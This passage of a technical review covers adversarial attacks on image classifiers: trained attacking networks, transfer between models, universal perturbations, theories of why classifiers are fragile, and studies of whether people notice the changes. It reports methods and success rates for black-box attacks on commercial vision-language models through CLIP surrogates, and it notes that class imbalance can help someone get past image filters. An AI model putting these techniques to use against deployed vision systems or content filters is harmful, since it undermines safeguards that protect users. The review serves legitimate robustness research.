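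The static version trains the copy only on ordinary images, so the copy agrees with the target on those. The attacking network then follows the copy's gradient to unusual images that the copy misclassifies, but the target doesn't share many of these mistakes. In the dynamic version, if an altered image fools the copy but not the target, the copy learns the target's output for it, and the same alteration no longer lowers the attacking network's loss in the next round. The copy only has to match the target on the kinds of images that the attacking network produces.

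The digit results also suggest that retraining the copy made up for most of what the attacker lost by guessing the wrong architecture. Xiao and colleagues gave their copy the same architecture as model C, and static distillation worked far better against model C than against the other two. With dynamic distillation, the gap between the three models shrank to less than 4 points.

This method needs more queries because every round sends new altered images to the target classifier. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many queries they used, which matters if a service limits the number allowed.

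Papernot and colleagues had already proposed using queries to the target to train a local "substitute model" and then attacking the substitute. Xiao and colleagues object that this relies on transfer, since an image that fools the substitute may not fool the target, and they present their own method as free of that weakness. This seems overstated, because AdvGAN also gets its gradients from a copy of the target, and its images also have to transfer from the copy to the target. Dynamic distillation adds a check against the target during training, which makes transfer much more likely.

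### Transfer without any queries

An attacker who can't query the target at all has to rely on transfer, and early attacking networks were bad at it. Baluja and Fischer's ATNs succeeded 82.5% of the time on their own target, but the digits they altered succeeded only 15.7%, 16.1%, 7.7% and 28.9% of the time on four other classifiers. The classifier with the 15.7% rate had the same architecture and training data as the original target and differed only in its random starting weights, so the ATNs had evidently learned to exploit one particular set of weights.

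These figures are for targeted attacks, so they leave out images that the other classifiers misread as a digit other than the target. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a 2017 study of large image classifiers in which Liu and colleagues easily found untargeted examples that transferred, but targeted examples rarely kept their target label on another model.

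Baluja and Fischer then trained new ATNs against three of the five classifiers at once, adding up the fooling losses. On those three, success ranged from 82.7% to 93.6%. On the two classifiers not used in training, it rose from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%, perhaps because a change that fools three classifiers at once depends less on the quirks of any one of them. That is a more likely explanation than larger changes to the digits, which could have resulted from three fooling terms competing with a single image term. When Baluja and Fischer doubled the penalty on changing the image, success on the two unseen classifiers rose slightly, to 37.9% and 70.2%.

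The same thing happens with photographs and per-image attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* includes tests of MI-FGSM, a repeated FGSM that carries over part of each step's gradient to the next. The attack fooled two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, on 14.5% and 28.1% of images when the surrogate was one convolutional network, ResNet-50. With four convolutional networks as surrogates, the rates rose to 32.2% and 65.3%.

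### Attacking networks trained to transfer

Later designs changed the loss as well as the number of surrogates. Naseer and colleagues' 2019 method, CDTP, uses a "relativistic" loss, which depends on the surrogate's outputs for both the original and the altered image. A standard fooling loss uses only the output for the altered one. CDTP can train on paintings and still attack photographs. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) instead trained on ImageNet photographs to attack classifiers built for other kinds of images.

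Salzmann and colleagues' 2021 method, LTP, attacks a middle layer's feature map because different classifiers tend to compute similar things in their middle layers, even if they reach their final answers in different ways. Damage to that layer in one classifier should therefore carry over to others.

For targeted attacks, Naseer and colleagues proposed TTP in 2021, which trains the attacking network to make the surrogate's output for an altered photograph resemble its output for real images of the target class. TTP measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two lists of probabilities. It also trains on randomly modified copies of each photograph and adds a term that compares how images relate to their neighbours. A later method, M3D, trains against two models and penalises disagreement between them. The idea is that an attack is more likely to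 transfer if even the most different surrogates respond to it in the same way.

### How well transfer works now

Papers on transfer have often compared new attacks with weak or unrelated ones. The February 2026 benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* tests more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 photographs, with the same budget of 16/255. The table shows untargeted success rates for a few of these attacks on four undefended classifiers. The first three calculate a new perturbation for each image, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The others are trained attacking networks.

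| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| FGSM, ten steps | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 90.1% | 79.8% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| CDTP | 99.2% | 95.9% | 38.3% | 68.7% |
| LTP | 99.8% | 98.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% |
| DSVA | 90.3% | 89.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% |

Running FGSM for ten steps instead of one raised the share of images that fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, from 49.2% to 99.6%, but the attack did worse on all four classifiers in the table. The extra steps fitted the perturbation to ResNet-50, much as ATN training fitted the digits to one classifier.

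OPS avoids this by applying many random transformations and small disturbances while it calculates the gradient, and keeping the changes that work across them. It is the strongest attack in the benchmark. LTP does about as well on the convolutional networks, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, but falls far behind on ViT. Trained attacking networks therefore no longer transfer best. They are still faster, since many recent per-image attacks calculate the gradient on many versions of each image.

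The ranking of the attacking networks in the table is less certain, because they probably trained against different surrogate classifiers. GE-AdvGAN, a later variant of AdvGAN, fooled VGG-16 on 90.1% of images but ResNet-50 on only 68.1%, which would be strange if it had trained against ResNet-50.

The benchmark also shows that earlier comparisons were unreliable. Several newer gradient-based attacks transferred less well than VMI-FGSM, an older attack they should have beaten. Some studies also test altered images as high-precision numbers in memory, but a real attacker has to save them as ordinary image files, which rounds every pixel value. The review recommends saving the images this way before testing them.

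Targeted transfer has improved a lot since 2017, but it is still harder than untargeted transfer. TTP made Inception-v3 give the chosen label on 32.8% of images and made ViT do so on 8.0%. M3D reached 59.0% and 32.5%. L2T, a per-image attack that learns which image transformations to combine, reached 79.4% and 41.5%.

### Vision-language models

Many systems now interpret images with a vision-language model, which takes in a picture and answers in text. Because such a model has no fixed list of labels, the attacker picks a target image, say of a beach, and alters a different photograph so that the model describes it as a beach. The surrogate models are usually image encoders such as CLIP, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, so the attacker alters the photograph until its embedding is close to that of the target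 image.

*AnyAttack* (2024) brought attacking networks to this setting. It first trained its network on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images, without labels. The network can target any image the attacker supplies, unlike an ATN, which is tied to one target class. The paper tested the attack on five open models, including CLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested it on commercial models alongside their own per-image attack, M-Attack-V2. Both tests used 100 pairs of images and a budget of 16/255.

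| Target model | AnyAttack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 49% | 98% |

M-Attack-V2 adjusts each photograph over 300 steps, using four CLIP encoders as surrogates. Its predecessor, M-Attack, compared one random crop of the photograph with one of the target image at each step. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive steps had almost nothing in common, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Vision transformers cut an image into a fixed grid of square patches, so even a small shift of the crop changes the contents of every patch. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops at each step, which keeps the direction they share and cancels much of the rest. It also aims at a few other images that resemble the target.

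The success rates depend on a lenient measure. GPT-6.1 Sol scored each answer on whether it carried the meaning of the target image, and a score of 0.3 was enough to count as a success. When an answer had to match every keyword people had written for the target image, AnyAttack succeeded only 2% to 12% of the time and M-Attack-V2 16% to 48%. The figures are also noisy, as Zhao and colleagues report both 76% and 58% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna at the same budget. In a larger test with 1,000 pairs on five of the six models, M-Attack-V2's rates were somewhat lower on every model, but it still came first.

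AnyAttack's success rate depends heavily on the size of the change. At 8/255, it succeeded on at most 9% of images for any of the five models tested, while M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 44% to 98%. At 4/255, AnyAttack's success rate was close to zero.

The choice of surrogate models can matter as much as the attack method. In tests on older commercial models, Zhao and colleagues ran their attack with two CLIP encoders that used patches 14 pixels wide. It succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4o and 6% of the time on Claude 3.7. With two encoders that used 32-pixel patches, it succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-4o and 70% of the time on Claude 3.7.

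### When the attacker guesses wrong

In most transfer experiments, all the classifiers are trained on the same data, usually ImageNet. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, noticed that this is unrealistic when they tried to test large technology companies' commercial services. They needed data to train a surrogate but did not know what data the companies had used.

They therefore measured what happens when the attacker's guesses are wrong. They chose three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google. They trained 72 classifiers in total, using three architectures on each set and class ratios from 50:50 to 20:80. Within each task, every classifier served as both a surrogate and a target.

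A mismatch between the surrogate's architecture and the target's had the clearest effect, making the attacks almost useless. A tight limit on pixel changes can't be the reason, since Alecci and colleagues let the attacks change pixel values by up to about 77 steps out of 255. The best of the seven attacks was TI-FGSM, the only one designed to transfer between models. Simple edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square, sometimes did better than the calculated attacks. They did better in 79, 81 and 101 of the 336 comparisons in the three tasks, mostly where the architectures differed.

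When the target had trained on a 20-to-80 mix of the two classes, it was easy to make the target mistake the rarer class for the more common one, whatever the class balance in the surrogate's training data. The reverse was very hard. This could help someone trying to get past a filter, because prohibited images are usually the rarer class. Attacks also transferred better in the hardest task, telling men from women, than in the easiest, telling bicycles from motorbikes, where the classifiers made almost no mistakes before the attack.

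These results look much worse for the attacker than those in the 2026 benchmark, partly because the attacks are older. Plain FGSM also transfers poorly between architectures in the benchmark. The tasks are also harder for the attacker, because an ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong labels, many of them close to the right one, while a cat-or-dog classifier has only one, which makes every attack on it effectively targeted. None of the seven attacks was a trained attacking network, so the experiment doesn't show how well LTP, for example, would work with the wrong data or class balance.

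For an attacker who lacks suitable data but can query the target, Alecci and colleagues point to "data-free" attacks, in which a generative network creates the images to send to the target and the surrogate learns from the target's answers. Without queries, the attacker can't tell which of the guesses were wrong. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme to detectors of faked images, with data and architectures that each match or differ.

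### Estimating the risk in advance

The owner of a classifier needs to find out how vulnerable it is to attacks built on surrogate models that someone else will choose. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test every attack from every possible surrogate. They propose testing with a few surrogates, including some that closely resemble the target and some that don't.

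Cox and Bunzel measure the resemblance between networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA). The tester shows the same images to two networks and records which images produce similar internal responses in each. CKA compares the two patterns and gives a score from 0 to 1. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. They suggest using more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one scoring 0.55 or more against the target and at least one scoring 0.35 or less. A regression on the results would then estimate the overall risk.

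The paper sets out this procedure but does not test it. It is doubtful that a handful of surrogates can represent all the others, since Baluja and Fischer's ATNs did worse on a classifier with the target's own architecture than on one with a different design. CKA compares what networks compute rather than how they are built, so it may handle such cases better. The estimate would also depend on which attacks the tester tried. In the 2026 benchmark, ten-step FGSM and OPS had success rates of 7.5% and 90.6% using the same surrogate against the same ViT classifier.

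## What the attacking network finds in the classifier

A high success rate doesn't show which property of the classifier an attack exploits, or whether a person could recognise that property. Some of the best clues come from universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to most images.

### One pattern for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns from a set of photographs, taken one at a time. If adding the current pattern to a photograph left its label unchanged, they calculated the smallest extra change that would alter the label, added it to the pattern, and cut the result back to the perturbation budget. They went through the set several times, until the pattern changed enough of the labels.

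Each pattern was built from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and changed pixel values by at most 10 steps out of 255. Depending on the classifier, the pattern changed the label on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs. Even a pattern built from 500 photographs, one for every two classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The patterns also worked on classifiers they weren't built for, and the one built for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of five others.

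A neural network can learn to produce these patterns. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained a "universal adversarial network" (UAN) that takes 100 random numbers as input. It never receives the photograph, so its output can't depend on what the photograph contains. Otherwise, the training loop is the usual one. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a universal version of GAP in much the same way, with one fixed random image as the input.

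*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to produce many different patterns. Its loss includes a term that is lower when two patterns, added to the same photograph, lead to different classifier outputs. The table gives the success rates of all four methods on new ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10 steps. NAG's figures are averages over 100 patterns.

| Method | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
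|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| UAN | – | 84.6% | 88.1% |
| NAG | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| GAP | 83.7% | 80.1% | – |

The UAN figures overstate the attack's effect because Hayes and Danezis counted every wrong label, including those that were wrong before the attack. When they reran the original search and counted the same way, the search scored 82.3% and 87.9%. The trained networks are therefore only slightly more effective than the search, though NAG's patterns transfer better to other classifiers. Those made for VGG-19 changed 65% to 81% of the labels on six others.

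Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on most photographs, with random noise of the same L2 size, equivalent to about 5 steps per pixel value. The perturbation changed 85% of the labels, while the noise changed 10%. For most photographs, noise would need to be about ten times larger to change the label. If the classifier's decision boundary ran in unrelated directions near different photographs, the best universal pattern would need to be about that large too. The boundary must therefore run in similar directions near very different photographs.

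To test this, they calculated the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many photographs and looked for directions the perturbations shared. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions, out of roughly 150,000, changed the label on nearly 38% of new photographs. An attacking network can therefore learn many things about a classifier that hold for almost any image. This may be why Baluja and Fischer's perturbation-only networks added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, although their loss did not require it.

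On GoogLeNet, a universal perturbation moved photographs from many classes to the same few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels take up large regions of the space of possible images. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports that a universal pattern behaves like an image whose own content outweighs that of the photograph underneath. Its method trains on enlarged crops of the pattern, combined with random noise, instead of real photographs.

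People can sometimes recognize this content. One of Poursaeed and colleagues' patterns contained a bird-like shape in a corner, though the network was not trained to draw birds. Their targeted patterns included shapes that resembled the target class.

### Features that predict the label but that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations carry real information about labels. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows to every image:

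E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a feature equals +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. If an attacker can move it by at most 0.1, a dog's value can fall only to 0.9, so the feature is robust and still a good guide. If the attacker can move it by 3, a dog's value can fall to −2, so the feature is non-robust, and the attacker can make a classifier that relies on it mistake every dog for a cat. Robust and non-robust features like these are equally useful on ordinary photographs. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features. Ilyas and colleagues think that classifiers rely heavily on non-robust features, which people don't use and usually can't see.

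Their main experiment tests whether such features exist:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sent every image of one class to the same other class.
3. They altered the image slightly, until the classifier assigned it to the target class.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target class, so that a picture anyone would call a dog might now carry the label "cat".
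5. They trained a new network on these images alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

The changes had an L2 size of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2 steps out of 255 for a typical pixel value. To a person, the new training set was full of wrong labels. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained on the original data scored 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with the fixed rule and 96.6% with the original data.

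The new network had seen cats only with other labels. It learned the label "cat" from faint patterns that the attack had added to pictures of other things. It could then use those patterns to recognise real cats, so they must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. If the attack had only exploited accidental flaws in the first classifier, the new network would have learned those flaws, which would not have helped it classify unaltered photographs.

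The fixed rule makes the test stricter than random targets do. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that with random targets, the attack may add a little visible information about the target class to each image. Because the original visible content is unrelated to the random labels, even a trace of added information would help the network. Goh found that this leakage could explain a small part of the test accuracy. Under the fixed rule, visible content consistently points to the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would fail the test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they included the fixed rule for this reason.

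The argument also accounts for transfer. Two classifiers trained on similar data are likely to learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the relabelled images. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinary classifier with that architecture.

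### Features and bugs

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no such features. The attack uses the target classifier and ten others trained on the same task from different random starting weights. At each step, it changes the image so that the target gives the wrong label while the other ten keep the right one. These images fooled the target 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images from ordinary PGD.

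Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on ordinary PGD images classified 23.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on the new kind. The second network had no useful pattern to learn, so it learned to match the visible objects with their wrong labels.

The 23.7% figure is a reason for caution about the original result. The same network gave 40.4% of the test images the shifted label, which matched the visible objects in its training set, so at this budget of 8/255 it had learned more from the visible objects than from the hidden patterns. With an L2 budget, the hidden patterns had slightly more influence, 33.2% to 27.3%.

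Nakkiran also showed that a classifier can become fragile when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 that had memorised the training set, including the wrong labels, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

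Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they meant only to show that fixing bugs would not remove all adversarial examples, not to attribute all of them to useful features. They also point out that Nakkiran's images don't transfer and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful, as they would expect if shared features cause transfer. Baluja and Fischer's altered digits rarely fooled even another classifier with the target's architecture and training data, so those early attacking networks had probably also found mostly bugs.

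Eric Wallace raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, that the relabelling experiment may distil the first network into the new one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, but that is their own hypothesis. If the first classifier's features were useless on ordinary photographs, copying them wouldn't help the new network classify those photographs.

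In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind is on CIFAR-10. For each successful attack, they checked how much the altered image changed the outputs of four other networks, trained in the same way from different starting weights. If the outputs hardly changed, they classed the image as a bug. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks at a budget of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Studies of transfer usually use a budget of 16/255, so the attacks in them probably rely mainly on shared features.

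Bugs were also easier to undo. Crawford and colleagues applied to altered images the same kinds of small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes they had used in training. After this, 86% of the images designed not to transfer went back to their original label, while 95% of ordinary PGD images kept the target label.

It is less clear how general the useful features are. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes an objection from 2023 that non-robust features are shortcuts, useful only to networks trained to classify labelled images. The paper itself identifies a set of unaltered test photographs on which robust classifiers do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends to medical images the claim that non-robust features are useful, and there too the isolated features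 look like noise to people.

### Explanations from geometry

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' feature account. The linear explanation shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, while the feature account explains why training produces weights that respond to such changes. Other theories attribute the classifier's vulnerability to its decision boundary, which may be tilted and too close to ordinary images.

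Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at the size of the region that a classifier assigns to a class. They started from many images of random noise and adjusted each one along the gradient until the classifier was more than 90% confident that it was, say, a cat. They then estimated how many independent directions these images varied in. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the images accepted as cats varied in about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10. For an ImageNet classifier, whose input images have 150,528 values, the figures were over 130,000 and about 20.

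If each class fills nearly the whole space, every photograph lies close to every class. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this distance for a simplified, ellipsoid-shaped region. The average squared distance from a random point to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of directions the region extended in rose to the maximum. Across 18 networks, those whose classes extended in fewer directions also tended to be more robust.

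The simplified model gives the right trend but the wrong scale. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while Ilyas and colleagues needed changes of only 0.5. The measurement is also partly circular. If a tiny change turns noise into a confident "cat", the resulting images will be almost as varied as the original noise. A high count may therefore partly be another sign of the fragility it is supposed to explain. For CLIP, the count was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", so it seems to have little to do with the meaning of the class.

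Another recent explanation concerns how networks store features. An ImageNet ResNet-18 calculates scores for 1,000 classes from 512 internal numbers. At most 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so some of the 1,000 class directions must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

If five features are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, raising one of them by 1 raises the reading of each neighbour by about 0.31 and lowers each of the other two by about 0.81. Ordinary images tend to activate few features at once, which keeps this interference small. But an attacker can nudge many features slightly, choosing the directions so that the side effects add up in favour of the target class.

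Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks whose feature directions they could read directly. They calculated the best possible perturbation from those directions and compared it with the one PGD found. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. As the feature arrangements in different networks became more alike, transfer between them rose from 5% to 98%. The arrangement depends on correlations in the training data, so this explanation of transfer is close to that of Ilyas and colleagues. Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

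Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training, which makes a network more robust, changes superposition. That doesn't establish that superposition made the classifier fragile. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because features that an attacker can flip raise the loss, so the network drops them and has fewer left to store. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a formula for the attack does not prove that superposition causes the vulnerability.

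### Shapes that people can recognise

A single perturbation usually looks like noise, and the explanations above don't rule out that perturbations are meaningless to people. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that the noise contains features people can identify. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and generated perturbations for each one against 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph.

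The averaged perturbations contained visible shapes, such as the outline of a shark or a frog. Menn and colleagues made them with a repeated version of FGSM, showed people only these averages, and asked them to choose among the 20 classes. On average, people named the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers did not test people on perturbations from a single network, but the classifier VGG-16 labelled 5.5% of those correctly and 56.0% of the averaged ones.

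In these untargeted attacks, the shape is a kind of negative of the object in the photograph. Adding it lowers the contrast of the parts that identify the object, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. With every pixel value changed by about 5 steps out of 255, perturbations from a single network cut the average accuracy of four classifiers from 81.8% to 63.3%. The averaged perturbations cut it to 13.2%. Keeping only the part of the perturbation that covered the object left accuracy at 32% to 37%, depending on the attack. Keeping only the part over the background left it at 61% to 69%, although the background was the larger area.

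In targeted attacks, the altered images sometimes gained features of the target class. A hen altered towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest, and a Siamese cat altered towards "tiger" gained clearer stripes. This happened only when the two classes were closely related. There are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, and different networks made different changes, which cancelled out when averaged.

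Menn and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the relabelling experiment, since a new network could learn from recognisable traces of the target class. It also weakens the claim that people can't recognise any of the features classifiers use. But the evidence that perturbations mask the original object is stronger than the evidence that they add features of the target class. Most of the shapes that people recognised belonged to the object already in the photograph, and a perturbation that only lowered the contrast would contain that shape too. Averaging also removes anything specific to one network, including the bugs that Nakkiran isolated, so the perturbation that an attacking network learns from a single classifier may contain both recognisable features and bugs.

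### What "without human insight" means

An attacker can train an attacking network without knowing anything about shark outlines, shared boundary directions or superposition. Training works the same way whichever explanation is right, so its success is not evidence for any of them. Researchers learned what they know about the weakness from further experiments on the altered images, such as retraining on them, averaging them or ruling out those that transfer.

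The attack still depends on other kinds of human knowledge. People choose the loss, the budget, the surrogate and the distance measure that stands in for human eyesight. Zhao and colleagues improved their attack on vision-language models after working out how vision transformers divide an image into patches. They had to understand how the models process images, but not which features the models use to recognise a beach.

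The trained attacking network doesn't explain the classifier either. Its weights store a way of changing images, and finding out why it darkens a particular patch would require interpreting this network as well as the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as classifiers rely on non-robust features, no explanation of their decisions can be both faithful and meaningful to people. Menn and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic for at least some of the features classifiers use.

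Being able to produce the harmful patterns doesn't show how to repair the classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on photographs altered with universal perturbations from a set of ten made for that network. They then computed a new universal perturbation, which changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7% before the extra training. After a second round of training with ten new patterns, the figure was 80.0%.

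## Can people see that an image has been altered?

Menn and colleagues showed people averages of perturbations without a photograph underneath, whereas an adversarial example has a single perturbation on top of a picture. Whether people notice that perturbation depends on the size and kind of change, and to a surprising degree on what the experimenter asks them.

### Asking which picture looks more realistic

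In 2018, Xiao and colleagues showed 100 pairs of images, each a photograph and a version altered by AdvGAN, to 50 workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The alterations had a budget of about 2.5 steps out of 255. Each pair appeared for two seconds, and the worker then had unlimited time to pick the image that looked more "visually realistic". Each worker judged at most 20 pairs. The workers picked the altered image in 49.4% of the 500 choices, and guessing would give about 50%.

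Xiao and colleagues concluded that the altered images are about as realistic as the originals. This doesn't show that people can't see the change, because nobody asked the workers which image was altered. A worker might see that one picture is grainier and still have no opinion about which is more realistic. If half the workers choose the grainy version and half choose the smooth one, the result is 50% even though all of them saw the difference.

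Some of the originals may have looked odd too. They came from the image set of a 2017 attack competition. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) rejected that set for their own experiments in *SCOOTER* because it contains pictures with watermarks, colour filters and artificial backgrounds. With 500 independent choices, the margin of error is also about 4.4 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be as low as 45%.

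### Asking which picture is the altered one

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested directly whether people can see that an image has been altered. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online studies, and told them what to look for. Each person first saw a clean photograph and one altered with a budget of 8/255. They then saw a second pair, in which the altered photograph was changed by only 1/255, to warn them that some changes are hard to spot. After that, they viewed 50 photographs of birds one at a time and judged whether each had been altered. The paper mentions no time limit.

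The 50 pictures were ten photographs, each in its original form and in four copies altered by up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255. People almost always missed the smallest changes. They noticed the changes in most of the 4-step copies and in more than 80% of the 8-step copies.

Four in five of these pictures were altered, so a participant who called every picture altered would have caught every attack. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean pictures that people call altered. Pictures altered by only 1/255 look practically the same as clean ones, so if people rarely called those altered, they probably weren't calling everything altered. Seeing each bird in all five versions, including the original, may also have helped participants, because it gave them a chance to learn what the clean picture looked like.

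Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested photographs of faces in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*. Their perturbations are meant to protect the people in the photographs. If someone trains an image generator on the altered photographs to fake pictures of a person, the results come out spoiled. The perturbations target a generator rather than a classifier, but the limit on pixel changes works in the same way.

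Twenty-six volunteers saw 30 pairs of images at each budget, with each original beside its altered version. They were asked which image was altered and could answer "first", "second" or "both images are the same". They were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance level for a question with three options, and conclude that changes of 4/255 are indistinguishable in practice. This doesn't quite follow, because "the same" was never the right answer. A volunteer who saw no difference and always said so would score 0%, while one who always guessed between "first" and "second" would score about 50%. A score of 35% could mean that people answered "the same" for 30% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, or that they answered "the same" for 65% and correctly identified the altered image in the rest. The published figures separate only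 right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show which happened. The results at 8/255 and 16/255 are safer, since guessing alone would not take a group much above 50%.

In both the bird study and the face study, detection rose steeply as the budget grew. The exact level differed between them, perhaps because the bird photographs were small (224 by 224 pixels) and the faces were high-resolution. Neither study used a trained attacking network. Of the experiments described here, only AdvGAN's tested images made by such a network, and its budget was so small that people would probably have missed most changes anyway.

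At 16/255, the usual budget in studies of transfer, the volunteers picked out nearly nine in ten altered faces. Zhao and colleagues used the same budget in their main tests on vision-language models, and ran what they call a small human study. They report that images from M-Attack-V2 look comparable to those from its predecessor and better than those from the other attacks they tested. This ranks the attacks but doesn't show that people can't see the changes. The ranking is plausible because attacks with the same budget can change an image by different amounts. M-Attack-V2 changed pixel values by about 10 steps on average, and AnyAttack by about 14.

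### The budget is a poor guide to what people notice

An experiment with adversarial patches more clearly distinguishes how visible a change is from how large it is allowed to be. A patch confines the change to one region, in this case a square covering 14% of the picture. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, compared patches from an ordinary PGD attack, which changed pixels by up to 16/255, with patches from their own attack, which has no limit on how far a pixel may change.

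Twenty-eight people, all with a background in machine learning, each saw 20 pairs of clean and altered images. For each pair, they chose whether the left image, the right image, both or neither was adversarial. They found the PGD patch 94.5% of the time and the unlimited patch 4.2% of the time.

The difference comes from where and how the second attack makes its changes. People notice changes less in busy textures, such as grass, than on smooth surfaces or along edges. Dutta and Zhang's attack therefore scores each part of the picture by how much neighbouring pixels vary, and looks for a place that is both busy and important to the classifier. It then penalises changes more heavily at the smoother pixels. It also adjusts a pixel's red, green and blue values together, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its basic colour. PGD takes none of this into account, so it changes smooth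 areas, such as a clear sky, as readily as busy ones.

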